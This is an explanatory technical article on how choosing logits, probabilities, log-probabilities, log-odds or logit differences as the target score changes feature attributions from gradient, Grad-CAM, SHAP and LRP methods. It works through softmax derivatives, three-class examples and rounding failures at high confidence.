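# Explaining logits or probabilities: how the choice of output score changes attributions for classifiers and policies

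## What does an attribution method explain, and where does the softmax come in?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each part of the input (such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a question or a column in a patient's record) a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. People usually see the result as a heatmap over an image or a ranked list of features. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found that the attributions concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions.

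*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines a model as a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns one real number. An attribution is a list of d numbers that distributes credit or blame for f(x) among the features. But an image classifier with a thousand classes outputs a thousand scores, each of which can be expressed as a logit or a probability. Before applying an attribution method, the user has to pick one of these scores or combine several into one. The result is the target score, the number whose value the method divides among the input features.

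### Logits, probabilities and policies

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe the usual layout of a classifier. A stack of layers processes the input and ends in a layer with one output per class. These outputs are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and they can take any real value, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

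$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Each probability therefore depends on all the logits, while each logit is a separate output of the previous layer.

Take a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and rabbit, and an image for which the logits are z = (2.0, 1.3, 0.2). The exponentials are about 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, with a sum of 12.28, so the probabilities are p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) after rounding. The classifier's answer is "dog". (The logits (12.0, 11.3, 10.2) would give the same probabilities, since adding one amount to every logit changes none of them.)

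A policy has the same structure, with actions in place of classes. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, a policy is a model that maps an observation to a probability for each available action. If the three outputs above stood for "left", "right" and "jump" in a video game, the same logits would give the same probabilities, and a player that draws its actions at random from the policy would go left about 60% of the time in that situation. A language model also has this structure, and its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

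### Five target scores for one class

Suppose that somebody wants to know why the model favoured the first class, dog. At least five numbers could serve as the target score.

| Target score | Definition for class c | Value for the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z_c$ | 2.0 |
| Probability | $p_c$ | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c$ | −0.508 |
| Log-odds | $\log\big(p_c / (1 - p_c)\big)$ | 0.413 |
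| Logit difference | $z_c - z_k$, for one named alternative k | 0.7 against cat, 1.8 against rabbit |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It equals the logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits, here 2.0 − 2.508. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss for that class, which training normally reduces when the class is the correct one.

The log-odds compares the class with all its rivals combined. It equals the class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the *other* logits, here 2.0 − log(3.67 + 1.22) = 0.413. The logit difference, which is also the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, compares the class with a single rival that the user chooses. The question "why dog?" can therefore be answered with a different logit difference for each of the other classes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a study that decomposes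 a language model's token scores into internal features, lists the token logit and the logit difference as separate families of scores, each with its own coefficients.

In statistics, "logit" traditionally means the log-odds, but in work on neural networks it means the raw output before the softmax. The two are the same for a model with one output and a sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of the softmax), but they differ with three or more classes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) measures a "log-odds score" between an original class and a target class. For a softmax classifier, the log of the odds between two named classes is the difference between their logits, which the table calls a logit difference.

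### The families of method

**Input gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and took its magnitude as the pixel's importance. A large magnitude means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The method requires a score that is differentiable at the input and uses only its derivative, so adding a constant to the score doesn't change the importance map.

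Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced **Grad-CAM** for image networks. It uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The target score also has to be differentiable here, but with respect to the feature maps.

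A gradient describes how the score changes near the actual input. The other families of methods mostly compare the input with one in which the features are absent. The baseline is this reference input, or the set of values that replace absent features. For images it is often a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

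An attribution measured against a baseline is complete if its values sum to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline. Each feature's value is then a share of that total, whose size depends on which target score is used. Suppose the three-class model outputs logits of (0, 0, 0) for the baseline, so each class has a probability of one third. The total is then 2.0 for dog's logit, 0.27 for its probability, 0.591 for its log-probability, 1.106 for its log-odds, and 0.7 for the logit difference between dog and cat.

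**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this method, which moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates gradients of the target score F on the way. Feature i receives

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and the attributions satisfy completeness. In practice the integral is a sum over 20 to 300 points. The target score must be differentiable almost everywhere along the path, and its behaviour at all the intermediate, half-faded inputs enters the result.

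**Occlusion and Shapley values.** Occlusion covers a patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score fell. It treats each patch separately, so the attributions need not add up to any particular total. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory as a way to divide a joint payoff, do have a fixed total. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the SHAP method on these values. In SHAP, the average prediction serves as the baseline score, and adding all the attributions to it gives the model's output. The paper calls this property "local accuracy", and it is the same as completeness. Computing exact values takes too many runs for most models, so users rely on approximations.

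Occlusion and the general form of SHAP need only the value of the target score on altered inputs, not gradients, so they work on a model that exposes only its probabilities. Four of the five target scores are available for such a model, because the log-probability, log-odds and logit difference can be computed from the probabilities, but the logit cannot.

**Backward propagation rules.** *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the target score at the top of the network and passes it down layer by layer. In its basic form, each neuron splits its share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same at every layer down to the pixels. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) instead passes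 down the *difference* between the score at the input and the score at a reference input, so it satisfies completeness with that reference as the baseline.

These rules require access to the network's internals and a choice of where the backward pass begins. LRP also needs a target score whose zero is meaningful, because it divides up the whole score rather than a difference. Bach and colleagues assume that an output of zero means maximal uncertainty, so they would subtract 0.5 from a probability. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which applies LRP and other methods to language models, states explicitly that the credit sums to exactly the number the backward pass starts from.

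### One winner, several explanations

None of these procedures determines which of the five scores to use. Simonyan and colleagues used logits. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the score before the softmax, but add that any differentiable output can be used, and Lerma and Lucas report finding implementations that use the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define their model as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability, although their proof of completeness covers any real-valued function. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit for multiclass problems. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes LRP as starting from the model's output with any final softmax layer removed.

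The usual choice of output score differs between methods. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods in general for not clearly distinguishing between explaining logits and explaining probabilities. For the Grad-CAM family, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods use the score before the softmax and that the choice is still debated.

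For a given input, the logit, probability, log-probability and log-odds all rank the classes in the same order, which can make the choice between them look harmless. The logit difference picks out the same top class if it is checked against every rival. Dog is the only one of the three classes with a positive difference against both others, whereas cat's logit is 1.1 above rabbit's but below dog's. The different totals under completeness would also matter little if they were only a change of units, since rescaling a heatmap doesn't change the order of the features.

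The order and signs of the features' attributions can change, though. Suppose that covering one patch of the image changes the logits for dog, cat and rabbit from (2.0, 1.3, 0.2) to (1.5, 0.2, 0.2). Dog remains the top class. Its logit drops by 0.5, so occlusion on the logit counts the patch as evidence for dog. But its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so occlusion on the probability counts the same patch as evidence against dog. The patch's contributions to the log-probability and the log-odds are also negative, at −0.07 and −0.19. Its contribution to the logit difference is −0.6 when dog is compared with cat and +0.5 with rabbit.

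Such disagreements also occur in real models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a test that changed only the target score and kept the model, prompt and output token fixed. The rankings of the prompt's tokens for the logit, log-probability and probability agreed only moderately. Their pairwise Spearman correlations, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones, were between 0.47 and 0.62.

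## How is the explanation of a probability related to the explanation of a logit?

Only the softmax lies between the logits and the probabilities, so its derivative determines how the gradient of a probability differs from the gradient of a logit. The same relation holds for other attribution methods only if they use gradients linearly.

### The derivative of the softmax

Write $S$ for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that $p_c = e^{z_c}/S$. If the logit of class c rises slightly and the other logits stay where they are, both the numerator and $S$ grow, and the quotient rule gives

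$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{S} - \frac{e^{z_c}\, e^{z_c}}{S^2} = p_c(1 - p_c)$$

If the logit of a rival class k rises instead, only $S$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{e^{z_c}\, e^{z_k}}{S^2} = -p_c\, p_k$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for rabbit, dog's probability has a slope of 0.24 with respect to dog's logit, −0.18 with respect to cat's and −0.06 with respect to rabbit's. The three slopes sum to zero because raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The slope for cat is three times the slope for rabbit because cat has three times the probability.

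An input feature usually affects all the logits at once. By the chain rule, its effect on the probability is the sum of its effects on the logits, each multiplied by the slope for that logit. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input features,

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} p_c\, p_k \nabla z_k = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{j} p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

The last sum runs over all classes, including c, and is the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients. So the gradient of a class's probability is that probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's logit and this mean. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), an extension of Grad-CAM, contains this identity. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) derive it for a classifier made of explicit equations. They interpret it to mean that a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's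 score by more than the weighted average over all classes.

The features in the derivation don't have to be pixels or words. *ACE* (2025), a method for editing the facts that a language model recalls, uses the same formula to score single neurons inside the model. It multiplies the neuron's effect on the chosen token's logit by $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is that token's probability, then subtracts the neuron's effects on the other tokens' logits, each multiplied by that token's probability. It omits the leading factor $p_c$ because it scores effects on the log-probability.

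### Three scores with one direction

Dividing the identity by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, since $\nabla \log p_c = \nabla p_c / p_c$. The log-odds leaves the class itself out of the sum of exponentials, so its gradient is

$$\nabla \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} w_k \nabla z_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

The weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and are what a softmax over the rivals alone would give. For dog, they are 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for rabbit. Comparing the formulas shows that

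$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}, \qquad \nabla \log p_c = (1-p_c)\,\nabla \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Both factors are positive because a softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds therefore point in the same direction at any one input. Each feature has the same sign and rank in all three, and the heatmaps are identical after rescaling. The gradients differ only in overall size, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor 1 − p for a different task, attributing a language model's behaviour to its training documents. It shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p.

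Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, arrived at the log-odds gradient by seeking a contrastive explanation, one that covers why the model chose a class over the others. Their "weighted contrast" takes the attribution for the target class's logit and subtracts the attributions for the other classes' logits, using the same weights $w_k$. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent, up to the positive factor, to explaining the probability. Explaining the probability also takes less computation, because it needs one backward pass instead of one for each class.

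A small test by Lerma and Lucas fits the algebra. In their example, replacing the probability with the log-probability made a barely visible difference for Grad-CAM but a visible one for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that collects gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the actual image. The factor relating the gradients of the two scores changes from one of those inputs to the next, so switching scores no longer rescales the whole map by a single number.

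*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.47 between the attributions for log-probability and those for probability. The paper explains the differences between its three scores by their input gradients, and notes that the probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the token's own probability. But multiplying by one positive factor can't reorder the prompt's tokens, so plain gradients at a single input would have given a correlation of 1 for this pair. Some other part of the procedure must have produced the disagreement, and combining gradients from several inputs could do so.

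### Three features in reverse order

The gradient of a single logit has no such constraint. Suppose the image contains three features. Slightly increasing feature A, perhaps fur, raises all three logits at a rate of 3. Feature B, perhaps a leash, raises only the dog logit, at a rate of 2. Feature C, perhaps a long muzzle, raises the dog logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the cat logit at a rate of 2.

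| Feature | Effect on the logits (dog, cat, rabbit) | Dog's logit | Weighted mean of the logits | Dog's log-probability | Dog's probability | Dog's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 2 |
| C | (1, −2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.5 |

The logit ranks the features A, B, C, and the probability ranks them C, B, A.

Feature A has the largest effect on dog's logit, but it has the same effect on the mean, so the two cancel. Using the slopes, A adds 0.72 through dog's logit and subtracts 0.54 through cat's and 0.18 through rabbit's. Changing A by any amount would leave all three probabilities the same.

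Feature B affects only the dog logit, so its effect on the probability is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. The mean in the table is 1.2 rather than 0 because the average includes the dog class, with a weight of 0.60.

Feature C contributes 0.24 by raising dog's logit and 0.36 by lowering cat's logit, since lowering a rival's logit raises dog's probability. The total is 0.60, so more than half of C's importance for "dog" is evidence against "cat".

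C ranks above B because cat is dog's strongest rival. The log-odds gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the logit differences, with a weight of 0.75 on dog against cat and 0.25 on dog against rabbit. C scores 3 against cat and 1 against rabbit, while B scores 2 against both. If cat and rabbit swapped probabilities, the effects on dog's probability would be 0.36 for C and 0.48 for B, so B would rank first even though each feature's effect on the logits stayed the same.

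Other ways of contrasting classes lack this weighting. Wang and Wang discuss a "mean contrast", which subtracts the plain average over the rivals, and a "max contrast", which subtracts only the strongest rival. The mean contrast would give 2 to both B and C, and the max contrast would give 2 to B and 3 to C. Neither is generally proportional to the gradient of the probability, although all these contrasts are the same when there are only two classes.

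These are rates of change, and they hold only for small steps. A full unit of C would move the logits from (2.0, 1.3, 0.2) to (3.0, −0.7, 0.2) and dog's probability from 0.60 to 0.92, whereas extending the gradient in a straight line would predict an impossible 1.20. An exact version for finite changes exists. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for language models that write out their reasoning, replaces each probability in the identity with a logarithmic mean, which is the change in the probability divided by the change in its logarithm:

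$$\Delta p_c = \ell_c\Big(\Delta z_c - \sum_j \frac{\ell_j}{\tau}\,\Delta z_j\Big), \qquad \ell_j = \frac{\Delta p_j}{\Delta \log p_j}, \qquad \tau = \sum_j \ell_j$$

For feature C, the logarithmic means are about 0.75, 0.11 and 0.08. The weighted mean change in the logits is 0.57, and 0.75 × (1 − 0.57) gives the actual rise of 0.32. The change in probability still depends on the class's own logit change minus an average over all classes, but the weights now depend on where the step ends as well as where it starts.

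The three normalized scores also still partly agree when a user covers one patch at a time. The probability, the log-probability and the log-odds all rise or fall together, and they rank the patches identically, because each is an increasing function of the probability and every comparison starts from the same image. However, the relative sizes of the attributions can differ.

In practice, the logit and the probability also sometimes give similar maps. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw no qualitative difference when one class dominated and the runner-up had a probability near zero. They suggest that the remaining rivals' maps then largely cancel in the weighted sum, leaving little to subtract. They also measured gradients for 145 target classes on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that classes with higher logits tended to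 have larger gradients, which would make a dominant class's map outweigh its rivals' maps even further. Both explanations depend on how trained image networks behave. The identity does not guarantee similar maps, as feature A shows.

### Binary classifiers with one output or two

Many binary classifiers have a single output z and apply a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope is again p(1 − p), but there are no rival logits, so

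$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

When the logit is the log-odds, explaining the probability instead of the logit changes only the scale of a gradient map. All the features keep their signs and their order, and at p = 0.60 every value shrinks to 0.24 times its size.

A binary classifier can also have two outputs and a softmax. In that case $\nabla p_1 = p_1 p_2(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$, so the explanations of $p_1$ and $z_1$ can differ. For example, a feature that raises both logits at a rate of 3 has a large effect on $z_1$ and none on $p_1$. Wang and Wang prove for linear models that the difference between the two outputs' weights corresponds to the single output's weights when both models learn by gradient descent. The logit of a one-output model therefore already includes the contrast between the classes, which neither logit of a two-output model does alone. In practice the two designs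 can train differently and end up with different predictions, as Lumadjeng and colleagues note for their own method.

### Which methods keep the relation

The identity also holds for the attributions of any method that is linear in the gradient, so that the attribution for a sum of gradients is the sum of their attributions. Gradient times input is linear in this sense because it multiplies every gradient in the identity by the same feature value.

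Grad-CAM qualifies up to its last step, because its averaging and weighting are both linear. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* writes the result as follows, where $E_k$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class k before the final ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero):

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

If the map for dog also highlights a region that supports cat, the subtraction weakens or removes that region. The same proof also applies to HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies feature maps and gradients location by location without averaging.

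The formula does not hold for the maps that a user sees, because those have gone through a ReLU. Suppose that at one location the three logit maps have the values of feature C, (1, −2, 0). The formula gives an attribution of 0.60 for dog's probability. Applying a ReLU to each map first changes the values to (1, 0, 0), which removes the evidence against cat and lowers the result to 0.24. A location with the values of feature B gets 0.48 either way, so combining the maps after the ReLU would wrongly rank B above C.

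Taking absolute values is worse. It turns C's values into (1, 2, 0), and the formula then returns −0.12, which has the wrong sign. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values in their saliency maps, so one can't reconstruct the map for a probability from the finished maps for the logits. With two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so taking absolute values gives both classes the same explanation.

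The gradients of the probability, log-probability and log-odds still point in the same direction after a ReLU or an absolute value is applied, because both operations leave a positive factor unchanged.

Wang and Wang therefore drop Grad-CAM's final ReLU to obtain contrastive maps. To extend the approach to two more methods, Eriksson and colleagues similarly had to remove the ReLU from XGradCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, and the absolute value from FullGrad, which also takes the network's bias terms into account. They concede that removing the absolute value heavily alters FullGrad. The modified method produced entirely negative maps, which they had to normalize before any contrast appeared.

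Propagation rules raise the problem at every layer. DeconvNet, for example, is an early method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues explain that at a ReLU layer, a gradient passes wherever the layer's input was positive, while DeconvNet passes only positive backward signals. If the backward signal is 2 from one class and −3 from the subtracted share of a rival, DeconvNet blocks the combined signal of −1, but it would pass the 2 if the signals were sent back separately. The map for a combination of logits is therefore not the same combination of their individual maps.

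To preserve the total at the softmax, layer-wise relevance propagation would have to divide dog's probability of 0.60 among the three logits. But multiplying each logit by its slope gives 0.48, −0.234 and −0.012, which add up to about 0.23. The explanation therefore depends on where the rule assigns the missing 0.37. A user could avoid the softmax by placing the value 0.60 directly on dog's output and propagating from there, but this produces the logit's map on a smaller scale.

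Wang and Wang point out that layer-wise relevance propagation matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, and that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also match it if the network has no bias terms. These equivalences help only with explaining the logits, before the softmax is applied. For Integrated Gradients, the softmax's slopes change along the path from the baseline to the input, so the explanation of a probability combines the logits' maps with weights that depend on the whole path, not just the input.

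### Does evidence against a rival count?

The best-known argument for logits comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who were working on image generation rather than attribution. To generate a picture of a class, they searched for the image that maximized the class's logit minus a penalty on large pixel values. They chose the logit because an optimizer can raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the optimization to focus on the class in question. In the running example, logits of (1.0, −2.0, −2.0) would raise dog's probability from 0.60 to 0.91, although dog's logit has halved. They also tried maximizing the probability and report that the results were "not visually prominent", without giving a measurement. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, also reports that when generating images, the easiest way to raise a class's probability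 is often to make the alternatives unlikely.

The argument is convincing for generated images, because the search can produce any image, including one that merely fails to look like a cat, and such an image doesn't show what the network has learned about dogs. But attribution explains a fixed image, and if the muzzle in that image lowers the cat logit, this is a fact about how the model processed the image. The paper also uses the class score for its saliency maps, but gives no separate argument for doing so.

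Those who prefer the probability think an explanation should include a feature's effect on rival classes. Wang and Wang cite work in philosophy and the social sciences according to which people who ask why something belongs to one class implicitly ask why it doesn't belong to another. The classifier's decision is also comparative, since it chooses a class with a logit of 2.0 if the highest rival logit is 1.3, but not if it is 2.5. Lerma and Lucas note that when $c$ is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, so the gradient of that one probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, while capturing it with logits requires all of them. Because the usual loss functions apply a softmax even when a programmer passes them logits, they also reject the view that the logits are the network's real outputs and the softmax is only a convenient display.

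*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's logits to its internal components, acknowledges that because it stops at the logits, it structurally misses mechanisms that work by suppression, such as certain attention heads in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

An explanation of the decision that leaves out the rival classes therefore omits part of the cause. Simonyan and colleagues' concern still applies to how people read the result. Someone who sees a heatmap for "dog" is likely to assume that the bright regions look like a dog, but the map for a probability doesn't separate regions that raised dog's logit from regions that lowered cat's. The softmax derivative lets a user report the two effects separately. Of feature C's 0.60, 0.24 came through dog's logit and 0.36 through cat's. Computing the split takes one backward pass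 for each logit that matters.

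## Why do gradients of a probability vanish when the model is confident?

A probability can't rise above 1. Once a model is nearly certain of a class, adding or removing a little evidence for that class barely changes its probability. The gradient measures the effect of such small changes, so it becomes tiny.

The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p), and the gradient of the log-probability equals the gradient of the log-odds times 1 − p. The table shows both factors for two classes whose logits differ by a given margin. With more than two classes, the same numbers hold if the margin is the log-odds.

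| Margin | Probability | Factor for the probability, p(1 − p) | Factor for the log-probability, 1 − p | Factor for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |

The gradient of the probability is about 5,500 times smaller at a margin of 10 than at a margin of 0. If removing a feature lowers the margin by 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50 from a starting margin of 1, but only from 0.99995 to 0.99988 from a starting margin of 10.

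Lerma and Lucas suggest the log-probability as a third option that may deserve attention. Its gradient also vanishes when p is close to 1, because its factor, 1 − p, is then almost equal to the probability's factor, p(1 − p). However, the log-probability keeps a usable gradient for classes that the model considers very unlikely. At a margin of −10, its factor is 0.99995, while the factor for the probability is again 0.000045.

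The log-odds has no upper limit, and its gradient doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p) that shrinks the probability's gradient. Suppose dog's logit in the running example rises from 2.0 to about 11.6 while cat and rabbit stay at 1.3 and 0.2, which raises dog's log-odds to 10. The log-odds gradients for the leash (feature B) and the muzzle (feature C) are still 2 and 2.5, as they were when dog's probability was 0.60, because the weights on cat and rabbit depend only on those two classes' logits, which haven't changed. The probability gradients for the same features have fallen from 0.48 and 0.60 to 0.00009 and 0.00011.

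### Small gradients within one input and across inputs

The muzzle's value is 1.25 times the leash's in all of these cases, because the same factor multiplies the value of every feature in an input. Programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which cancels the factor, so with exact arithmetic even a probability of 0.99995 would have a usable Grad-CAM map.

A small gradient is harmless if the next step rescales it, which weakens a common argument for logits. Lerma and Lucas name vanishing gradients as the problem with using probabilities in Grad-CAM, and conclude that methods prone to this problem may do better with logits. Where small gradients do cause trouble, the log-odds also avoids them, and unlike a single logit, it still compares classes.

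The choice between log-odds and probability can change which features rank highest when we compare or average gradients over several inputs, for instance to find which features a model relies on across a dataset. Suppose one image has a margin of 0 and another has a margin of 5. In the first image, the log-odds gradient is 1 for the collar and 0 for the muzzle. In the second, it is 0 for the collar and 10 for the muzzle. The average log-odds gradients are 0.5 for the collar and 5 for the muzzle, but the average probability gradients are 0.125 and 0.033, so the collar now ranks first.

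An average of probability gradients thus mostly reflects the inputs on which the model was undecided. It is appropriate for finding where a small change could alter the model's probabilities, but misleading as a summary of what evidence the model generally uses, because confident predictions hardly contribute to it.

### When the probability rounds to exactly 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and when the model is highly confident, rounding error can ruin an attribution map that would be fine in exact arithmetic. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure "Softmax Collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They studied it as a cause of stalled training, but gradient attribution uses the same backward pass through the softmax.

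*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains how rounding makes a confident probability exactly 1. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. The top class then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator of the softmax, and the other classes together contribute $e^{-m}$, where m is the margin. The usual 32-bit format is much less precise near 1 than near 0, and adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves it unchanged. Above a margin of about 16.6, the other classes contribute less than this, so the denominator and the probability both round to 1.

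The threshold is about 36.7 for 64-bit numbers but only 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning. A softmax in bfloat16 can therefore return a probability of exactly 1 when the true value is 0.996.

For the logits (9, −9, −9), which have a margin of 17.3, Barron and colleagues found that standard 32-bit functions return zero for the top class's log-probability and for the gradient with respect to its logit. The true gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which a 32-bit number can easily represent. The result is zero only because the program adds this small value to 1 and then subtracts 1.

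The slopes for the rivals' logits don't go through this step, so they survive until the margin reaches about 88. Between 16.6 and 88, the backward pass ignores the top class's own logit but still counts its rivals. The resulting map need not be blank, and it can be badly wrong. If dog's margin is 20, the three features from the running example should receive values in these proportions:

| Feature | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit rounding |
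|---|---|---|
| A (fur), raises all three logits equally | 0 | −3 |
| B (leash), raises only dog's logit | 2 | 0 |
| C (muzzle), raises dog's logit and lowers cat's | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The map now shows the fur as strong evidence against "dog", although the fur affects no probability, and the leash no longer appears. Rescaling can't fix the map because the ratios between its values are wrong. Standard software produces the same error with log-probabilities.

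Occlusion attributions can also vanish when the model is confident. If covering a patch lowers the margin from 25 to 18, the 32-bit probability rounds to exactly 1 both before and after, so the patch gets an attribution of zero.

Barron and colleagues fix the error by summing the rivals' exponentials separately and never adding the 1 directly. Their gradients stay accurate up to a margin of about 88. Someone who can't replace the softmax code can compute the log-odds from the logits, because that formula sums only the rivals' exponentials. Computing the log-odds from the probability as log(p/(1 − p)) fails when p has rounded to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Rounding also limits what users can recover from a service that exposes only probabilities. If the service reports four decimal places, every margin above about 9.9 gives a reported probability of 1.0000.

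It is less clear how often trained models reach such margins. Training pushes them toward larger margins, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without regularization, and collapse set in earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. Barron and colleagues derived that when weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) opposes this growth, the margin settles near 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold, under a default setting of the popular Adam optimizer. Their experiments on modular addition matched this prediction. These results come from small networks on arithmetic tasks, so they don't show how often large image or language models reach such margins.

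### Saturated hidden units

Units inside a network can also saturate, which can make the gradients of the logits vanish too. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 10 × min(1, ears + muzzle), and both features are present with a value of 1. Removing both would lower the logit by 10. But their sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature leaves the logit unchanged, and its gradient with respect to each feature is zero. The gradients of the probability and the log-odds are also zero for these features, unless the features affect another class's logit.

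Changing the target score doesn't fix saturated hidden units. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) list neuron saturation among the weaknesses of gradient methods and point to methods such as Integrated Gradients as a remedy. Hidden saturation can also change the ranking of features, because it suppresses the gradients only of features that act through the saturated units, whereas the softmax factor shrinks all gradients equally.

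A user can tell the two causes apart by computing the log-odds gradient from the logits. If it has a normal size while the probability's gradient is close to zero, the softmax is the cause. If it is also close to zero for a feature that clearly matters when removed, the softmax isn't the cause. A single feature can also have a zero gradient because it moves all the logits together, as the fur does.

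### ReST, a sum of the logit and the log-probability

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows a case where Grad-CAM fails on the probability. The image network ResNet-18 classified a photograph as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. In another photograph, of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the target class, the logit's map wrongly highlighted the dog, while the probability's map did not.

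The paper attributes the axolotl failure to the rivals' near-zero probabilities, which shrink the whole map toward zero, but rounding is a more likely cause because normalizing the heatmaps should undo a uniform shrinkage. A probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ means a margin above 34.5, about twice the 32-bit threshold. Programs also often add a small constant when they normalize, to avoid dividing by zero, which would keep a map with values near 10⁻¹⁵ dark.

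To combine the strengths of both scores, the paper proposes the Residual Softmax Target-Class score, or ReST, which adds the logit to the log-probability:

$$U_{\text{ReST}} = z_c + \log p_c$$

With $E_k$ again standing for the Grad-CAM map of class k's logit before the final ReLU, the map for ReST is

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The sum is the map for the log-probability, and it fades as the model becomes confident. The first term doesn't fade, so ReST still highlights the axolotl. But for a very confident prediction, ReST explains only the logit and no longer compares classes.

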